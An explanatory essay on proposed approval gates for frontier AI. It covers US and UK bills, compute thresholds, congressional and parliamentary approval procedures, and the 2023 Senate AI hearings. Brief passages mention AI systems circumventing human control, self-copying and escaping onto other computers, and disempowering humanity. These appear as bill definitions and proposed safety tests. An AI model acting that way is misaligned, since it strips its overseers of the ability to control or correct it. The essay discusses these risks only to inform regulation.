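# Government and Legislative Approval Requirements for Frontier AI: Bills, Hearings and Campaigns

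## What an approval gate is and five questions to ask of one

An approval gate is a legal rule that forbids an activity until a named body permits it. Such rules are common in dangerous industries. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, and the Federal Aviation Administration must certify each type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Since 2023, lawmakers, companies and campaign groups in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed similar rules for the most advanced artificial intelligence. The proposals differ, often by a few words of a bill that headlines omit, in what they would forbid and in who could give permission, which might be an agency, a minister or the elected legislature.

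### Frontier AI and superintelligence

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a trained program, made up of a very large set of numbers called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training as it works through text and other data. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for AI licensing based on aircraft certification, defines frontier AI as any generally capable model near the state of the art. The models that meet this definition change over time, and GPT-4 and the first Gemini met it in 2024 but no longer do. A company has to know before it starts work whether a law applies to it, so most drafters have replaced "near the state of the art" with a number, usually the amount of computation used in training.

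"Superintelligence" ordinarily means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. Bills define it by what a system can do, but they set different tests. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, requires three traits: long autonomous operation, performance that matches or exceeds that of humans across most domains, and a potential capacity for self-modification that could plausibly circumvent human control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill of that name from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives a looser test. A system qualifies if it either matches human performance across "a broad range" of domains or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Both bills set the performance threshold at matching humans, which is lower than the ordinary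 meaning of the word. A system about as good as a person at many kinds of work, with no capacity to modify itself, would meet only the Sanders test.

### Where a law can step in

The earliest point is the data centre, which houses the specialised chips that companies use to train and run models. Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on AI data centres, which Gizmodo reported would last until Congress passes laws meeting a set of conditions. The next point is training, which for a frontier model takes large sums of money and much advance planning. Once training ends, the developer can use the model inside the company, and may do so long before releasing it to the public or without ever releasing it.

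Readers of a bill most easily miss the internal use stage, because the word "deploy" may or may not cover it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deploying as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could use a finished model for its own research without deploying it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, names internal use separately and covers it. Covering internal use matters if the concern is theft of the model or loss of control over it, since either can happen before any customer has access to it. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the main obstacles to enforcing a licensing scheme, so its design has two gates. A regulator authorises the training run and later checks the finished model against requirements it has drawn up with the developer along the way.

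### Gates and the rules that resemble them

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a current example of an approval gate. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Four other kinds of rule can superficially resemble approval gates.

A notification duty requires a company to tell the government something. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

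A testing duty requires a company to submit a model for examination. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before they deploy their largest models, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would produce a report on each model, but the bill sets no standard a model has to meet, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model even if its report was alarming.

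A stop order halts an activity that is otherwise lawful. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. With a stop order, the government has to notice the danger and make its case, whereas an approval gate requires the developer to make the case for safety.

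Under an outright ban, no one can grant permission. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. One bill can combine several of these rules. The same bill would pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has safety rules in place, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described the bill as in effect a permit system. The bill can be both a ban and a permit system because the two descriptions concern different clauses.

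A requirement is an approval gate if someone has the power to refuse. A bill's phrasing is a poor guide to whether it creates one. "No person may deploy … unless" sounds like a gate, but in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill it introduces the testing duty. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the company pays a fee, but no official has the job of judging whether the model should exist.

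A notification duty can still be the first step towards an approval gate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a path in which companies first give notice of large training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do, and eventually need a regulator's approval in advance, as rocket launches do.

### Counting training compute

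Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which at peak speed performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Laws and bills set their thresholds far higher, commonly at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the total by ten.

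For the most common kind of large language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. The six comes from the work that each parameter does for each token: roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction and four when the computer works out how to correct it. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

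6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This model is above a threshold of 10²⁵ and below one of 10²⁶. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, which here gives a range of about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10²⁵, so a rough estimate is enough to place the model between the two thresholds. To cross 10²⁶ with a model of the same size, the developer would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

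The Commission also allows developers to calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With chips that peak at 989 trillion operations a second and run at half that rate, the same model would need about 20 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips for about 53 days. A cloud company that rents out the chips could check such a figure without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler list this as an advantage of using compute as a legal trigger, along with its low cost and the fact that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities.

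The formula covers only the main training run on a fixed body of data. Developers then train the model further, including through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its score on each attempt. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to count this later training, partly because it usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. That advice is now dated, because developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning. Even in 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after the main run could raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. With a fivefold gain, the model in the example would perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, but the formula would still put it below 10²⁶.

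A law can count more computation than the formula does. The FRONTIER Act adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total. The Commission's guidelines include the computation a developer uses to generate private training data, even for samples it discards. But they exclude the computation used to train a "parent" model whose abilities a developer transfers into a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A small model can therefore get much of its skill from computation that isn't counted in its own total.

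A developer can also make a finished model more capable by using more computation when it runs, either letting it reason at greater length or having it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could lift a model from below a threshold to the level of models above it, though it also notes that many such techniques eventually gain little from more computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that researchers have come to see training-compute thresholds as useful for pre-screening but insufficient as the sole basis of a regime. That seems right. In a bill, a compute threshold can determine which models need approval, but it is a bad way to decide which of them receive it, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against using it for such high-stakes decisions.

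### The five questions

Five questions are usually enough to find out who would decide under a bill:

1. What is caught?
2. At what stage?
3. Who approves, and by what standard?
4. What happens if nobody acts?
5. Who can change or lift the rule?

The answers to the first two questions are mostly in the definitions, which can include tests of company size as well as a compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so the same model could carry different obligations depending on which company developed it.

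The standard for approval matters as much as which office applies it. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private assessors would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a dangerous model could pass if it were useful enough. A bill that required proof of safety would reject that model on the same evidence, and a bill with no standard would leave the decision to whoever held the office.

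The fourth question is about the default, or what happens by law if the approving body does nothing. The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required American companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but, as *Certified Safe* recounts, it gave the regulator only 60 days to refuse, after which the company could sell. Congress lengthened the period to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Stop orders can also have a default that favours the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Sanders pause has the opposite default, because development stays frozen for as long as the regulator has no rules.

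The last question is about powers that can quietly undo the rest. Compute thresholds go out of date, and Heim and Koessler give reasons to lower them as better methods produce more capable models with less computation, or to raise them if models above the threshold turn out to be harmless. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's threshold itself. The FRONTIER Act would let an official in the Commerce Department raise its threshold but not lower it, so the official could exempt models from the law but could not extend it to capable models trained with less computation.

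### One clause, two defaults

Suppose a bill contains this invented clause:

> No person may release to the public an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until the Secretary has certified that the model poses no unreasonable risk to public safety. If the Secretary has not decided within 90 days of receiving a complete application, the application fails.

A second version is identical except for its last word, which is "succeeds".

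Neither version would require approval for the 400-billion-parameter model, because its training compute of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations is below the threshold. Both apply only at public release, so a developer could train a far larger model and use it internally for years without approval. The Secretary decides each case by a standard ("unreasonable risk") that the clause does not define.

Suppose the Secretary's office loses half its staff and ten applications arrive in a month. If the word is "fails", the ten models stay off the market, and their developers have a strong reason to lobby for a better-funded office. If the word is "succeeds", all ten can go on sale on the ninety-first day without anyone having examined them, and a Secretary who wanted to avoid blame for either a refusal or an approval could just wait. The second version is still a gate, since the Secretary can refuse, but with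 an understaffed office it works as a 90-day notice period. Much would also depend on who decides that an application is "complete", because the 90 days do not begin until then. If the drafter had left out the second sentence, the word "until" would keep the ban in force, and a developer tired of waiting might have to ask a court to order a decision.

The clause gives nobody power to change the threshold, so changing it takes a new law unless another part of the bill grants that power. Neither version gives legislators a vote on individual models. To give them one, a drafter could make each certificate depend on a joint resolution of Congress, which passes both houses and goes to the President, or, in the United Kingdom, on regulations under the affirmative procedure, which Parliament must vote to approve.

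## How a law can leave the final decision to the legislature

A legislature that creates an approval requirement can keep the power to grant permission, or give it to an agency or minister while retaining some way to intervene. Drafters have a few standard ways to do this, and an outright ban leaves elected members the most control.

### A ban that only a new law can lift

An activity under such a ban stays illegal until the legislature passes another statute. In the United States that takes a majority in each house of Congress and the President's signature or, if the President vetoes the bill, two-thirds of the members voting in each house. The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence has this form, and the proposed moratorium on AI data centres has a clause requiring a later law to end it expressly. Officials still have some influence, because someone has to decide whether a particular system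 fits the law's definition of what is banned.

A later legislature can repeal a "permanent" ban, like any ordinary statute, by the same steps used to pass it. The repeal can be a paragraph in a long spending bill that members support for other reasons. A clause saying that the ban ends only if a later law expressly ends it gives some protection against accidental repeal, but a later Congress can repeal that clause too. In practice, inertia protects a ban, because party leaders largely control what comes to a vote and most bills never get one.

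### Approval by joint resolution

A law that requires a joint resolution for each permission is close to a ban, because a joint resolution has the force of a statute and Congress could lift a ban by statute anyway. The main difference is that drafters usually add a timetable that forces Congress to vote on a fixed text after an agency has studied the case.

The *Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny Act of 2025* (REINS Act) would apply this method to federal regulation in general. Senator Rand Paul introduced the Senate version. A "major" rule, chiefly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, would have no force until Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The majority leader of each house would have to introduce the resolution within three of that house's working days. Committees would lose control of it after 15 such days, no member could amend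 it, and Senate debate would end after two hours. A house that had not voted by the 70th day would have to vote on that day. If the resolution had not become law by then, the rule would fail, and neither house could consider another resolution on it under this procedure until a new Congress took office. The President could put a major rule into effect once, for 90 days, for example by citing an emergency or national security.

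The timetable is easier to change than the approval requirement. The bill states that either house can change its own procedure at any time, so a Senate majority could drop the two-hour limit without passing a new law.

Congress would vote on the regulations that set up a licensing system, but probably not on a licence for a single AI model, because the bill excludes "any rule of particular applicability".

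The REINS Act's stated purpose is to stop Congress from handing too much of its power to agencies, and its supporters generally expect it to reduce regulation. Its effect on AI would depend on what the law allows when there is no rule. Where companies can train and release models without permission, blocking an agency's safety rule leaves them free to continue. Under the Sanders pause, however, blocking safety rules would prolong the restrictions, because the pause can't end without them. If the REINS Act were also in force, those rules would probably count as major, and the pause would last until Congress and the President approved them, unless the agency could use the bill's exemption for deregulatory actions.

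The House version had made no progress since its referral to committee in January 2025, according to the legislative tracker Congress Docket. In a letter published by the National Consumer Law Center (2026), a group of organisations that oppose the bill urged congressional leaders to keep any similar language out of a budget reconciliation bill, which could pass faster because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

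### Disapproval, and why one house cannot keep a veto

Under a disapproval rule, an agency's decision takes effect unless the legislature acts against it. For about fifty years, Congress often wrote a simple version of this rule, called a legislative veto, that let one house, or both together, cancel an agency's action by a resolution that never went to the President. The Supreme Court ended it in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

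Jagdish Rai Chadha stayed in the United States after his visa expired. He conceded that the government could deport him, but an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The immigration statute allowed either house of Congress to cancel a suspension, and the House of Representatives cancelled Chadha's without debate or a recorded vote, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the case.

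The US Supreme Court treated the House's vote as an attempt to make law, since it changed what the government could do to Chadha. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the Court that, under the Constitution, such an act requires "passage by a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President". Presentment means sending a measure to the President to sign or veto. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He was uneasy about the ruling's breadth because Congress had put legislative vetoes into "literally hundreds" of statutes since the 1930s.

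A one-house veto fails the first part of Burger's test, and a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass but the President never receives, fails the second. Some older statutes still rely on concurrent resolutions. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, lets Congress use one to stop certain nuclear exports that the President has authorised over the objections of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Kerr and Nikitin (2026) warn in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a Congressional Research Service primer, that passing one could invite a legal challenge. A power to cancel a federal AI licence may likewise not survive in court if the law lets Congress exercise it by "concurrent resolution" or by a vote of "either House".

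In *Chadha* the Court struck down the veto but left the rest of the Act in force, so the executive kept its power to suspend deportations and the House lost its check on that power. The same could happen to an AI bill with a one-house veto, leaving an agency free to license models and Congress with no special power over its decisions. A drafter can guard against this by adding a clause that ends the licensing power if a court strikes down the veto.

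Since *Chadha*, a disapproval rule has needed a joint resolution to be safe from this objection. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act contains a disapproval rule of this kind, and an approval rule for harder cases. American companies can export reactors or reactor fuel to a country only if the United States has a cooperation agreement with its government. The Act lists nine conditions for these agreements, including a guarantee that the recipient will not use transferred items for a nuclear explosive. The President can exempt an agreement from a condition after finding that the condition would seriously harm nonproliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security.

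The President first consults two congressional committees for at least 30 days and then submits the agreement to Congress for another 60. As Kerr and Nikitin explain, an agreement without exemptions can take effect after the 60 days unless a joint resolution of disapproval has become law. An agreement with an exemption can take effect only if a joint resolution of approval has become law by then. In both cases, the Act has the resolution introduced automatically, gives committees 45 days to report it and then expedites the vote. The count of days pauses during some long adjournments and restarts from zero if Congress adjourns its final session before the period ends.

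The default therefore depends on whether the President has departed from conditions Congress set in advance. An AI bill could copy this by letting a licence that met every safety test in the statute stand unless Congress disapproved it, and by requiring Congress to approve any licence issued with a test waived.

Kerr and Nikitin class every agreement in force as non-exempt, so there is little experience with the approval rule. Congress passed separate Acts for India in 2006 and 2008 that relaxed some requirements and approved the agreement. It had also used ordinary legislation for China in 1985, when it approved an agreement but barred export licences until the President had reported on China's nonproliferation policies and certified that China would use the exports peacefully. After a further suspension over the Tiananmen Square crackdown, the agreement went into operation in 1998. Ordinary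 legislation let members set conditions that a yes-or-no resolution could not have included.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 is the existing disapproval rule for federal regulations in general. Its record suggests that disapproval works best against rules made under a President who has already left office. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*, a page kept by Congress's audit office, lists an April 2026 resolution that overturned a land order from January 2023 and a December 2025 resolution that overturned a land-use plan from November 2024. In both cases, a new President could sign a resolution undoing the previous administration's work. Presidents have little reason to sign resolutions against their own agencies' rules.

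### Counting the votes

Suppose an agency licenses a new frontier model for release. The President favours the release, but 260 of 435 representatives and 58 of 100 senators oppose it, and every member votes.

Under a disapproval rule with an expedited procedure, the opponents pass their resolution by 260 to 175 in the House and 58 to 42 in the Senate. The President vetoes it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators, so the opponents are 30 votes short in the House and nine short in the Senate. The company can therefore release the model. The support of 146 representatives or 34 senators would have been enough for the President to protect the licence.

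Under an approval rule, supporters of a model's release must pass a resolution. If opponents defeat it in either house, the model stays off the market, and the President has nothing to sign or veto. Each house can therefore block a release on its own. *Chadha* prohibits a one-house veto, but it does not prohibit this, because a house that declines to pass a law is not making one.

The Senate's debate rules can change these numbers. Senators can normally filibuster a measure, which means prolonging debate until 60 of them vote to end it. An expedited procedure prevents this by setting a time limit. Without that limit, 41 senators could block an approval resolution that the President, the House and the other 59 senators all supported. Under a disapproval rule, a filibuster could also block the model's opponents. If they had only 58 senators, they could not bring their resolution to a final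 vote, and the President would not need to veto it.

| | Disapproval rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Result if Congress does nothing | The licence stands | The licence has no effect |
| Votes needed to stop a model the President favours | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| The same, if senators can filibuster | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 218 representatives or 41 senators |

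Which side needs a supermajority depends on what happens if Congress does nothing. If the licence stands unless Congress objects, opponents need two-thirds of both houses to override a President who vetoes their objection. If the licence needs Congress's approval, opponents need at most a majority in one house to block it, while supporters may need 60 senators. If an independent agency licensed a model that the President opposed, the President could veto the approval resolution, and supporters would then need two-thirds of both houses.

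Neither rule lets Congress grant a licence that the agency has refused, because both procedures begin with a favourable decision by the executive. To allow a model's release over the agency's objection, Congress would have to pass an ordinary statute.

### Regulations that need a vote in Parliament

British Acts of Parliament commonly let ministers fill in details through regulations, most of which are statutory instruments. The British bill on superintelligence would also leave some matters to regulations. The Act that gives a minister this power also sets how much say Parliament has over its use. Britain has no presidential veto, and no equivalent of *Chadha* prevents an Act from letting one House block regulations alone.

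Three procedures involve the possibility of a vote, according to Erskine May's *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, a chapter of the standard handbook on parliamentary practice:

- Under the negative procedure, regulations stand unless either House votes to annul them within a time limit, usually 40 days.
- Under the affirmative procedure, regulations have no effect, or no continuing effect, unless Parliament approves them. Normally both Houses must do so.
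- Under the super-affirmative procedure, a minister first puts forward a proposal, committees examine it and can recommend changes, and Parliament then votes on a draft.

According to the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*, about 75% of regulations go through the negative procedure and about 25% through the affirmative procedure. Under the negative procedure, any MP can propose a motion to annul, but the government does not have to find time for a debate. The Hansard Society's *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* describes how, in 2023, the time limit for annulment ran out before the Commons had debated two contentious sets of regulations, one on trade with Northern Ireland and the other on blocking a Scottish gender recognition law.

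Under the affirmative procedure, Parliament must decide on the regulations, but it usually discusses them only briefly. In the Commons, a committee of 16 to 18 MPs usually debates them for up to 90 minutes, and the whole House votes on another day without further debate. The Hansard Society's *Evidence to the House of Commons Modernisation Committee* (2025) reports that these committee debates last 30 minutes on average, and that eight in early 2024 finished in under ten minutes. The society also told MPs that they need better support to assess regulations on complex subjects such as artificial intelligence.

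Members can normally accept or reject regulations but cannot amend them. If a minister asked Parliament to approve the release of a model, MPs could not add a condition that the developer keep its parameters secret. The House of Lords Constitution Committee heard arguments for and against this limit for *The Legislative Process*, its 2018 report on delegated powers. The argument for it was that ministers make regulations so that Parliament can spend its time on larger questions, and that a power to amend could reopen disputes members had settled when they passed the Act. Lord Newby, the Liberal Democrat leader in the Lords, said that without such a power the process was "a pretty fair charade". The committee said that ministers should withdraw and revise regulations when Parliament finds faults in them, but it did not propose a power to amend.

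A more recent proposal, the Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill, would allow conditional amendments. It passed the Lords and reached the Commons in July 2025. In a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a minister objected that only the unelected Lords could start the process, which would leave elected MPs in the weaker position.

Parliament very rarely rejects an instrument outright. *The Legislative Process* cites a Hansard Society count of 16 rejections among more than 169,000 instruments since 1950, 11 in the Commons and five in the Lords. That comparison somewhat exaggerates Parliament's reluctance, because only about a third of those instruments came before it for scrutiny. Among that third, the rate would still be roughly one in 4,000.

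Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, lists 17 rejections in the Commons since 1945, including a few of documents that were not strictly statutory instruments. In six of these cases, the government itself had moved the motion against the measure, so the rejection was not a government defeat. The list contains one close parallel to a vote on a single AI model. In July 1996, the Commons refused to approve an order for one proposed railway under an Act on transport projects.

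The Lords last stopped a measure in 2015, when peers voted to delay cuts to tax credits, which the government later abandoned. The dispute led to a government review that recommended letting the Commons overrule the Lords on regulations. Peers have since rejected a series of motions to block instruments. The UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law rejected (House of Lords)* lists nine under the affirmative procedure between December 2018 and July 2025. In February 2026 an attempt to block public order regulations lost by 295 votes to 62, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026).

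On paper, the affirmative procedure is an approval rule and a stronger check than the American disapproval rule. But it usually gives legislators less independence than an approval rule would in Congress, because the ministers who propose the regulations normally lead the majority party in the Commons. The Constitution Committee concluded that, without a real risk of defeat or any chance to amend, Parliament was "doing little more than rubber-stamping". A defeat is also less of a setback for ministers than it would be for an agency under the REINS Act, because ministers can immediately introduce a revised version.

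Two variations can weaken the vote further. Some Acts require approval only the first time a minister uses a power, and the negative procedure after that. A bill drafted this way could give MPs a vote on the first model a minister permits, but on the second only if someone forced a vote. Other Acts let urgent regulations take effect at once and lapse if Parliament does not approve them within a set period, usually 28 or 40 days. The government used this procedure for coronavirus lockdowns, which it could lift if Parliament objected. It would suit an emergency ban on a model much better than an emergency permission to publish one, because nobody can recall a model's parameters once other people have copied them.

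### Reports without a vote

The weakest requirement is that the executive notify the legislature, with no vote for members. Section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act does this for arrangements that let foreign countries reprocess American nuclear fuel. The Secretary of Energy must send two congressional committees a report giving the reasons for the arrangement, then wait 15 days while Congress is in session. In an emergency, the President can switch to 15 calendar days. Members who object can hold a hearing or try to pass a law, but the arrangement can go ahead once the waiting period ends.

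Some British regulations also go to Parliament for information only, and others never go there. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Twelfth Report* describes a power that lets the Home Secretary change how immigration rules apply without informing Parliament. The Home Office agreed in autumn 2026 to notify Parliament in future, but the committee still called the scrutiny "unsatisfactory", according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office to notify Parliament of future immigration rules concessions*.

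Commencement orders, which bring all or part of an Act into force, usually need no parliamentary vote. An Act might forbid the release of any frontier model without Parliament's approval but let a minister choose when that section takes effect. Until the minister signed the order, developers could release models without that approval.

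## Licensing proposals in US Senate hearings and early bills

When American senators began to discuss AI licences in 2023, they showed little interest in keeping the final decision for Congress. A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held hearings on AI that May, July and September, led by its chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley. Five of the nine witnesses called for licences or endorsed them, and two more could accept them in some cases. Their spoken evidence compares as follows:

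| Witness | Position on licences | Systems | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (May) | In favour | Models above a threshold of capability | A new agency |
| Gary Marcus, New York University (May) | In favour | Products meant for about 100 million people | A new agency, partly modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Christina Montgomery, IBM (May) | "Potentially", for some tools | The riskiest uses | Mainly existing regulators |
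| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (July) | Asked for compulsory safety tests | New and more powerful models | Not named |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal (July) | In favour | Powerful systems, through licences for people and organisations | National and international regulators |
| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley (July) | In favour | Not specified | A national agency |
| Brad Smith, Microsoft (September) | In favour | The most advanced models and high-risk uses | An independent agency |
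| William Dally, Nvidia (September) | Acceptable "when necessary" | AI services in high-risk sectors | Not named |
| Woodrow Hartzog, Boston University (September) | Asked for bans and stronger liability | Harmful practices such as emotion recognition | Lawmakers |

### The first hearing

OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months before Altman, its chief executive, testified. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he at first suggested only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for powerful models. Senator Lindsey Graham later pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the agency should be able to revoke a licence.

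Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman proposed a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", a set of tests required before deployment, and audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Later in the hearing, he said a model should also meet safety standards before training.

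Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a statute would define the systems that needed a licence. Altman said the easiest way was a threshold of training compute, which might have to come down as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred to list capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the case for licensing rested on future systems and not on "what these models are capable of today", which implied that OpenAI's existing products would not have needed a licence.

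Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed a pre-release review based on audience size. Before releasing a product to 100 million people, a company would have to show why the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine its case. The agency would also monitor products after release and could recall them. Marcus had little concern about research or about releases to a million or even ten million people, which might reveal problems while they were still small. This approach works for a chatbot on a company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it, but it works badly for a model whose parameters anyone can download. It also would not cover a model that a company kept for internal use.

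Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Congress would define the most dangerous uses and apply the strictest rules to them, relying on existing regulators. Hirono doubted that this could work for a general-purpose model, since a person can ask the same system for a joke or for material to deceive voters. Under questioning from Senator Cory Booker, Montgomery accepted that Congress might eventually need a specialised agency as well.

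Hawley was the strongest opponent of an agency. He said regulators "usually get captured by the interests" they are meant to control, and he proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for example on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is itself a powerful tool. This threat can deter a company that expects to survive the harm and pay for it, but it protects less against harm too large for any company to compensate, the kind Altman's tests were meant to catch.

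Blumenthal told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that if those agencies lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them".

Nobody at the hearing suggested that Congress should vote on particular models. The senators saw delegation to an agency as the remedy for their own slowness. Graham wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress, which should be easy to create". Senator Peter Welch had concluded that an agency was essential because Congress could not keep up with the speed of technology. The senators asked far more about the agency's competence than about its accountability to them.

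### Tests that a model could fail

By the second hearing, Blumenthal had a list of measures he thought the two parties could agree on. The first was a licensing regime for companies "engaged in high-risk AI development", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's second *Oversight of A.I.* transcript (2024).

In his opening statement, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked that new models "have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release, but he did not ask for a licence. He wanted outside organisations and government national security experts to carry out some of the tests. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity specialists whether AI could help people misuse biology, and they found that existing tools could fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that systems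 two or three years later might fill in all of them.

Amodei's testing proposal would be an approval requirement, even without the word "licence", if failing a test kept a model off the market. He did not say who would set the pass mark or declare the result. He also warned that the science of testing was in its infancy and that companies could not easily find every dangerous behaviour without first deploying a model widely. Under any approval rule, a regulator could therefore approve a dangerous model in good faith because the tests had missed something.

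Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, wanted every licence holder to evaluate and reduce potential harm and allow independent audits. He also wanted regulators to restrict systems whose risk was unacceptable. Russell supported licensing along with outside testing, a national agency and an international body. He also proposed two powers that would apply after release, a compulsory "kill switch" for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and the recall of products that break the rules.

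The fullest academic case for licensing, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), appeared the same month. The paper, by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that frontier models raise three problems for ordinary regulation. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model. Capabilities also spread quickly, through theft, imitation or open publication. Together these problems weaken the case for waiting until harm occurs, and so also the case for Hawley's proposal to rely on lawsuits.

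Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to develop safety standards, require companies to register and report on their work, and then find a way to make companies comply. Licensing was the strictest enforcement option they discussed. They also warned that industry could capture a licensing system or that the system could slow useful innovation, so their argument supports building the standards and expertise first. Without standards, an agency would have little basis for deciding on license applications.

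### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Despite his doubts about agencies, Hawley endorsed one in September 2023, when he and Blumenthal published the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a short statement of principles rather than a bill. Conventus Law reported that the framework was published the week before the third hearing. At that hearing, Blumenthal said he hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2025).

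The framework called for an independent oversight body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework also included Hawley's preferred remedy, a right for people to sue over harm from AI.

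The framework leaves most of the important choices raised by the five questions to a later drafter. It identifies the systems it would cover only by example. It refers to companies and to development, but licensing a company is different from licensing a model. A company with good testing procedures might keep its licence while releasing a model that had performed badly in those tests, unless the statute also required the oversight body to approve each release. The framework does not specify what would happen if the body failed to decide or who could change the definition of a covered model, and it gives Congress no vote on licences.

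Smith, Microsoft's president, conflated licensing developers with licensing individual models in his testimony. "You can't drive a car until you get a license," he said, and a company should not be able to make a model available "until you pass through that gate". A driving licence lets the holder drive any number of cars, whereas each model would have to pass through Smith's gate. His written testimony, in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), called the framework "a strong and positive step". He also wanted the government to license the operators of cloud infrastructure, according to Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023), which would have added a check before training began. But he did not want one agency to decide everything. He thought the FDA, for example, should learn to assess AI and continue to approve drugs itself.

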